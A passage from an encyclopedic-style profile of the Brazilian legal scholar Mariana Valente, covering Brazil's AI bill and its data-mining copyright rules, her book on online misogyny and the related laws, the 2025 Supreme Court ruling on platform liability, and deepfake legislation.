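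The committee tried to vote on Gomes's text in 2024 but failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and resistance from right-wing senators, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. When the committee took the bill up again that December, Brasil de Fato reported that CNI, Google and Meta still opposed it. By then Gomes had left out a passage the companies had fought, which classed the AI systems of internet platforms as high-risk, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. His version also named the data protection authority as coordinator of a national system of AI regulators, whereas the commission had left the choice of authority to the government.

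Civil society groups had the opposite complaint, that the senators had given away too much. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the final text as a reasonable balance but regretted that it weakened the rights of workers, whom the constitution promises to protect from automation. Bioni co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, so its support for a bill based on the commission's work is unsurprising, and its criticism probably deserves more attention than its support.

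When the commission approved the draft, Juliano Maranhão, another member, said the commission had deliberately limited it to relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected, leaving employment and the environment to later policy. This explains why the original draft did little for workers whose jobs AI might replace, but not why senators cut back protections that were added to the bill later.

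The Senate passed the bill on December 10, 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held 12 public hearings between May 20 and September 30, 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) concluded from the hearings that Brazil was finding its own path, distinct from both American self-regulation and the more centralised European model. The bill was still in the Chamber in July 2026, when the IAB, a national lawyers' institute, examined it in *Indicação nº 76/2026* (2026).

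### Who may mine copyrighted works

The two main measures in the draft's section on innovation were the provision on data mining and a power for the new authority to authorise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision before the ordinary rules fully apply. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) quotes a later, separate proposal from the presidency under which federal bodies could pay for facilities to test AI for safety, encourage the state to buy innovative products, and support the local manufacture of components and research suited to Brazilian conditions.

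Lawmakers became steadily more cautious about text and data mining. The clause in Bill 21/2020, which Souza quoted in a newspaper article, let anyone use protected texts and databases to train AI, as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. Gomes's committee text limited the permission to research and educational institutions, journalism, museums, archives and libraries. Article 63 of the current bill omits journalism. The copyright scholar Schirru queried this omission at a public hearing, in *Direitos Autorais e o PL 2338/23*. The remaining institutions may mine works only if they obtained them lawfully, have no commercial purpose, use no more than they need and do not harm or compete with the owners.

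The bill is therefore fairly favourable to university researchers and to museums and archives, for which Valente had co-written a copyright manual. Souza had told the commission about a medical archive that gained some 21,000 papers on covid in under a year, far more than anyone could read but manageable for a computer. Article 63 would allow a scientist to look for patterns in them, but probably not a start-up that wanted to sell the resulting tool.

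One reason for the change is that AI changed. In April 2022 Souza assured artists that mining would not affect them at all, because it extracts information about works without offering them to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, the day before the commission approved its draft. Soon systems trained on songs, pictures and articles were producing new ones that could compete with the originals. In a letter to senators, the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other groups called the unlicensed use of works in training a clear violation of their rights and insisted that developers obtain licences first. Souza's assurance still holds for the covid researcher, but it is no longer a general answer to musicians and writers.

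The bill now contains rules that rights holders had wanted. Developers must disclose the protected material they use, owners can refuse to let them use it, and those whose works go into commercial systems can claim payment. Technology companies object that Brazilian firms will find it harder to train models at home, and they want the mining exception to cover businesses too. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed such an exception in the Senate, without a closed list of institutions.

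Maranhão offered a possible middle course between the two sides. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, he told the Chamber in September 2025 that Brazil should pay authors fairly when companies make money from generative AI, but without restricting innovation. He also wanted the new systems to include Brazilian culture, to avoid what he called digital colonialism. Valente had made a similar point in 2022 about foreign laboratories and Brazilian data. She was discussing mining for research and development in general, and did not say whether companies should have the same freedom as universities or should pay for it.

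Valente kept working on the question after the commission ended. In 2025, by then at St. Gallen, she was one of the examiners of *O debate regulatório sobre mineração de textos e dados e direito autoral* (Alvarenga, 2025), a doctoral thesis on text and data mining and copyright in Brazilian research, which Souza supervised. As of July 2026, the Chamber could still remove the copyright rules from the bill entirely. If it does, Brazilian researchers who mine protected works will remain subject to the 1998 statute and face the legal uncertainty that Valente described at the commission's first meeting.

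## St. Gallen and the book on online misogyny, 2022 to 2026

Valente moved to Switzerland at about the time the commission was finishing its draft. Her posts at Insper ended in 2022, according to the University of St. Gallen's Institute for Law and Economics (ILE-HSG), and she wrote in a book published in 2023 that she had recently begun teaching law in Switzerland. She is a tenure-track assistant professor of international economic law at the university, based at ILE-HSG. Her research and teaching there cover the regulation of the digital economy and fundamental rights online, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Assistent Professor Valente*, although international economic law usually means trade and investment.

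She stayed at InternetLab. In the 2023 book, she thanks Brito Cruz, Fernanda Martins and Heloísa Massaro as her fellow directors, so Antonialli had apparently left the management by then. She also chairs the law and policy strategy group of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers.

Her main publication since the move is *Misoginia na internet* (Valente, 2023), a history of how Brazilians argued about misogyny online between 2012 and 2022. It draws on InternetLab's studies of intimate images and of abuse against candidates, but covers far more cases and laws. The English edition, *Online Misogyny in Brazil* (Valente, 2026), is revised and expanded, with a final chapter that also discusses AI. An AI system helped translate it, and a human then revised it, mainly for content. Both editions have Creative Commons licences, but only the Portuguese one allows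 adaptation and commercial use.

The Portuguese edition was a finalist for the Jabuti Academic Award, a Brazilian book prize, according to the St. Gallen Symposium's *Prof. Mariana Valente*. Curzi de Mendonça (2023), who read the manuscript while writing a doctoral thesis, thanks Valente for helping to clarify its concepts. The shortlisting and the acknowledgement suggest that specialists found the book useful, but neither is a critical review of its argument.

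### What counts as misogyny, and what counts as violence

Valente follows the philosopher Kate Manne, who defines misogyny in *Down Girl* as the system that enforces women's subordination in a society that favours men. Sexism, for Manne, is the set of ideas that justifies that subordination. Manne calls the common definition of misogyny, hatred of women, naive. Nobody can see into an attacker's mind, so that definition makes misogyny almost impossible to prove and leaves victims with little to say. It also treats a political problem as a psychological one.

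Suppose a man who is kind to his wife and daughters sends abuse to a woman who commentates on football. His kindness hardly matters under Manne's definition of misogyny, because the abuse punishes a woman for taking a role he thinks belongs to men. Under the ordinary definition, his affection for other women is a reason to doubt that he is a misogynist. Valente adds that such hostility is a tendency and may fail, as when a woman receives the messages but shrugs them off.

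The surveys Valente cites fit this account better than the simpler claim that women suffer more abuse. In a 2021 American survey by the Pew Research Center, 43 percent of men and 38 percent of women reported online harassment, but 47 percent of those women said it happened because of their gender, compared with 18 percent of those men. An 18-country survey by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, also found little difference in how many men and women suffered harm online, with severe effects on mental health for 49 percent of women and 45 percent of men. The consequences stand out more in Brazil, where 60 percent of women said online harm had affected their freedom to express political opinions, compared with 38 percent of all respondents across the 18 countries.

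Valente also had to defend the word "violence". In 2015 students filming a documentary told her and her colleague Natália Neris that none of their other interviewees had used the word. That year she spoke on a panel about online gender-based violence at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in João Pessoa, in north-eastern Brazil. Opponents flooded the organisers' Twitter campaign with threats and pictures of women who had been beaten and raped. One opponent made a video saying the organisers should have written "abuse" instead of "online violence", and accused them of wanting to end free speech on the internet.

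Valente's reply is partly legal. The inter-American convention on violence against women, which Brazil adopted in 1996, covers any gender-based act that causes physical, sexual or psychological suffering, in public or in private. It does not require physical contact, so a threat sent by text message should have the same legal consequences as one shouted in the street. She accepts that the word "violence" is also a political choice, because it links what happens online to acts that people already condemn. The legal argument is strong for threats and intimate images but weaker for a single insult, since almost any hostile remark can cause some suffering, and Valente herself says that the boundaries of violence shift.

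### The laws and the case of Rose Leonel

Valente organises the book by the laws Congress passed, because each one shows which form of misogyny had become a public issue by then. She counts eight, and her introduction presents these seven:

| Law | Background | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Dieckmann Law, 2012 | Blackmailers obtained an actress's nude photographs from her email | Punishes breaking into computers and phones |
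| Marco Civil, 2014 | Two teenage girls killed themselves | Article 21 makes platforms liable if they ignore a victim's notice |
| Lola Law, 2018 | Men threatened the blogger Lola Aronovich for years | Has the Federal Police investigate misogynist crimes online |
| Law 13.718, 2018 | Group rapes and an assault on a bus | Punishes circulating intimate images without consent |
| Rose Leonel Law, 2018 | Leonel campaigned for victims of image abuse | Punishes recording or faking intimate images without consent |
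| Stalking Law, 2021 | Social media made persistent harassment easier | Punishes repeated persecution |
| Political Violence Law, 2021 | Gunmen murdered the Rio councillor Marielle Franco | Punishes harassment meant to obstruct women in politics |

Valente acknowledges that organizing the history around these laws reproduces some of the inequality in whom they are named after, and she tries to correct this with other cases and data. The women they are named after are mostly white and had access to the press. Franco was a black, bisexual councillor from a favela. Her murder set off the debate that led to the 2021 law on political violence, but that law is not named after her.

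Leonel's case began before any of these laws existed. In 2005 she was presenting a television programme in Maringá, in the southern state of Paraná. A former boyfriend emailed intimate images of her, some real and some faked, to her friends, family and professional contacts. He included her telephone numbers, and men rang to mock her or ask what she charged for sex. Other callers told the station to dismiss her. She lost her job within two months and never regained the same professional standing. Her son later moved to Europe with his father to escape the harassment. She brought four lawsuits, and in 2010 a court sentenced the former boyfriend to almost two years in prison. When Valente started her research in 2014, the images were still the first result in a search for Leonel's name.

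In 2013 the deputy João Arruda introduced the bill that would later bear Rose Leonel's name. He proposed to let judges order websites to take down intimate images within 24 hours, as a protective measure under the Maria da Penha Law on domestic violence. Other members of Congress attached bills that created crimes, and by 2018 the bill kept those crimes but no longer included the takedown order. A separate bill on group rape had passed first, after a video of 33 men raping a 16-year-old girl spread on Twitter. That law already made it a crime to circulate intimate images, which was the worst of what happened to Leonel, so the Rose Leonel Law punishes only recording or faking them.

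If Leonel's case happened today, a prosecutor would bring it for her. Her former boyfriend would face one to five years in prison for circulating the images, and up to two thirds more because of their relationship. The faked images could add six months to a year. But Leonel lost her job in two months and waited five years for a conviction, and a longer sentence would not have helped with either. Arruda's takedown order might have helped if a judge had acted quickly.

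### How Article 21 came about

By then Congress had given victims a quicker route through the Marco Civil. The two teenage girls in the 2013 press reports had killed themselves within days of each other that November, when the bill was in its last stages and the general rule in Article 19 was more or less settled. Alessandro Molon, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, later said the public reaction to their deaths had led to the exception for intimate images.

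Molon had already made one exception to the general rule, for copyright, after lobbying by the Globo media group and associations of broadcasters and record companies. Digital rights activists, who had not worked with feminist groups during the consultations on the bill, objected to the first draft of Article 21 because it did not say who could demand a removal, so anyone offended by nudity could have used it. Molon changed the text so that only a person shown in the images, or a legal representative, can send the notice, which must identify the material.

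Valente thinks it was probably the first law in the world to deal specifically with platforms' liability for intimate images their users post. She also thinks the exception fits the reasoning behind the general rule, because when the person in an intimate image wants it removed, there is little doubt for a judge to settle. In 2012, Google told Carolina Dieckmann's lawyer that it had technical reasons for not changing its search results. In August 2015, it announced a form victims could use to have such images removed from the results.

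Article 21 is much less useful in private chats. In 2015 a group of men in Encantado, a southern town of 20,000 people, used a messaging group to swap nude pictures of local girls. The pictures were on the men's phones, so there was no public page to take down. One girl handed in pictures to the police, and a trainee at the station posted them in the same group. Young women in the town organised a protest and wrote to newspapers, and the police then recommended charges against 40 people. They used the existing law on children and adolescents, so the problem had been a lack of will to apply it.

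### Whether to make misogyny a crime

Only one of the eight laws Valente counts, the Marco Civil, is not a criminal law. In 2023 feminists argued over whether to add another criminal law. The actress Lívia La Gatto had received a death threat after mocking men who see women as their enemies, and the psychologist Valeska Zanello started a petition to add misogyny to the law that punishes racism. Two members of Congress proposed bills to do the same. The philosopher Marcia Tiburi argued that such a law would set limits on violence even if it could not protect every woman. Supporters could also point out that the Supreme Federal Court had already extended the racism law to cover hatred of LGBT people.

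The writer Juliana Borges replied that a stronger penal system would deepen racial inequality, since Brazil's prisoners are disproportionately black. The anthropologist Débora Diniz, who had gone into exile in 2018 because of threats, called it an illusion for women to seek protection in criminal law.

Valente took a position between them. She doubted that this particular crime would add to the oppression of marginalised people, and thought it might cover some serious attacks that do not count as threats or defamation. But she did not want feminists to make it their priority. She argued that a civil law could define misogyny just as well and could make powerful men pay compensation. She also wanted protective orders designed for the internet, restorative justice, education, and an agency like New Zealand's NetSafe, which helps settle disputes over harmful messages outside court.

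Her best evidence against relying on new crimes is how the Stalking Law has been used. The law addresses a real gap. Valente followed the case of a woman whose former boyfriend kept creating new accounts to contact her, her friends and her colleagues, and most of his messages were individually lawful. But the law defines persecution loosely. In 2021 police in Manaus used it to investigate Sleeping Giants Brasil, a group that asks companies to stop advertising beside hate speech and disinformation. The complaint came from a television presenter who had lost advertisers over his remarks about LGBT people.

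The evidence for the alternatives is thinner. In 2021 federal prosecutors won a civil case over sexist remarks by President Jair Bolsonaro and his ministers, and the judge ordered the government to pay 5 million reais and spend another 10 million on campaigns about women's rights. The case shows that civil law can treat misogyny as a harm to women in general. But an ordinary victim would have to find a lawyer and identify her attacker, the same obstacle that had led Valente to support public prosecution of image abuse. Valente also does not show that New Zealand's system works better. Her case against relying on criminal law alone is convincing, partly because only 7 percent of Brazilian victims in the CIGI survey had gone to the police, but it does not establish that compensation would reach many of the others.

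### Whose freedom of speech

Valente takes seriously the usual objection to rules against misogynist speech, that vague definitions let powerful people censor their critics. The Sleeping Giants case is an example of this. She answers that people who make this objection consider only the attacker's freedom, and that a woman driven off the internet by abuse has also lost her freedom of speech, even though no official has censored her.

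Women who speak publicly about abuse also risk being sued. Aronovich, who has written a feminist blog since 2008, has faced eight lawsuits. One of the men who sued her said he would kill her when she arrived for the hearing, and she struggled to persuade the judge that attending was unsafe. In another case, a court barred the journalist Amanda Audi from discussing a man she had accused of rape, while he went on giving interviews about it. She won both cases he brought against her, but only the following year.

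Valente replies that both sides have free speech to protect. She does not say in her reply where to draw the line, and she knows that platforms often draw it badly. Instagram deleted work by the artist Elisa Riemer, who makes collages from old images of nude women, and told her it would show her posts to only a tenth of her followers for two months. In 2023 Valente concluded that the Marco Civil's model had reached its limits and that public rules should govern how platforms moderate content. She did not commit to a replacement for Article 19.

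### The Supreme Court's new rules for platforms

The Supreme Federal Court replaced much of it before Congress did. On June 26, 2025, the court ruled eight to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Brazilian supreme court modifies the internet civil framework and expands platform liability*. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteudo de terceiros*, explains that waiting for a court order did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights or democracy. The court's new rules apply until Congress passes a law.

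The ruling does not make platforms liable for everything their users post. Artigo 19 (2025), a free-speech organisation that shares its name with the rule, lists the separate categories the court created. The new rule for illegal content does not cover crimes against honour, such as defamation. Paid advertisements and bot networks form one category, and email and private messaging services form another.

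The court created a duty of care for the mass circulation of the most serious illegal content, which includes serious crimes against women. A platform breaches this duty through "systemic failure", meaning that it did not take adequate steps to prevent or remove such content. The ruling, as published by Migalhas, defines adequate steps as those that give the highest level of safety current technology allows for that type of service. One illegal post does not prove a systemic failure, so the notice rule of Article 21 applies instead.

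Under the old Article 19, if hundreds of accounts threatened to rape a woman running for mayor, the platform could wait for a court order before acting. Now it risks liability if it ignores her notice about a single threat, and it may be liable without any notice if it has no working system against such campaigns. The exception Molon wrote for intimate images has become the model for much of the law. Itabira Online reported that the court unanimously settled the final wording on June 17, 2026.

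*From Shield to Scrutiny* (2025), by Valente's InternetLab colleagues Massaro and Reis, analysed the decision. In *Online misogyny* (2026), a University of St.Gallen interview, Valente said that platforms now had specific duties concerning serious crimes against women, but that the consequences remained to be seen. In her view, platforms had changed since 2014 because of legal liability, pressure from feminists and foreign laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. She wants regulation because a legal minimum remains if public pressure fades.

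### Deepfakes and advice for Europe

Valente belonged to a working group on the impact of deepfakes at the Brazilian presidency's communications secretariat. In the February 2026 interview, she called deepfakes an "industrialization of image-based violence" and said Brazilian researchers had documented them in schools and election campaigns. She worried most about how cheaply and widely people could now make them. She thought the motive was the same as before. Leonel's former boyfriend had already sent out faked pictures in 2005.

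She said that 98 percent of deepfake videos are sexual and that 99 percent target women. The interview attributes both figures only to "research", so it is unclear how the researchers collected the videos. A count that began with pornographic websites would find mostly pornography. The figures are therefore better evidence that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women than that nearly all deepfakes are sexual.

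Brazil's 2025 deepfake law changes only one article of the Penal Code, on psychological violence against women, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 370, de 2024* (2024). The deputy Jandira Feghali introduced the law as Bill 370/2024, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on April 24, 2025. The article's basic penalty is six months to two years in prison. According to the text in JuruáDocs' *Parte Especial*, the article now increases the penalty by half if the offender used AI or any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice. Congresso em Foco's *Lula sanciona aumento de pena por uso de IA em crimes* (2025) also reported harsher penalties for circulating rape or sex scenes, but the Senate's official summary mentions no such change.

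The law therefore creates no new crime and places no duty on platforms or on the companies that make the tools. The Rose Leonel Law had already made it a crime to fake a nude picture of someone. Valente thought that in the 2025 law Congress had repeated the mistake of using criminal law to send a message while paying too little attention to enforcement, support for victims and platforms. She wanted AI developers to have a duty to prevent malicious use, and platforms to find and remove such images without waiting for a complaint. An article in Global Voices' *Brazil* (2026) went further, calling for Brazil to treat non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an "excessive risk" and prohibit them.

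A duty on developers would work best where a company runs the system and can refuse a request. It would do less about someone using a freely available model on a home computer, so in those cases the platform's duty to remove the result becomes more important. That duty is hard to carry out because, as Valente pointed out in the 2023 book, a moderator often cannot tell from a picture whether the woman in it is an adult or agreed to its publication. A platform that removed every doubtful image would delete work like Riemer's.

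In the University of St.Gallen interview, her advice to European regulators was mostly about how platforms work rather than individual posts. She said platforms should have to assess the risks of their algorithms and products, publish the findings, and let others audit them. They should also release detailed data on removal requests, a point she had made in 2023, when no platform published satisfactory figures on misogyny. She wanted them to look for coordinated campaigns as well as single posts. She also wanted civil society to help write and supervise the rules, and victims to get help using the internet safely again. She did not want regulators to try to remove all hostile speech, which she considered neither possible nor desirable.

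Brazil's Internet Steering Committee gave her its Internet Governance Highlights Award in 2025 for her work in this field, according to the St. Gallen Symposium.
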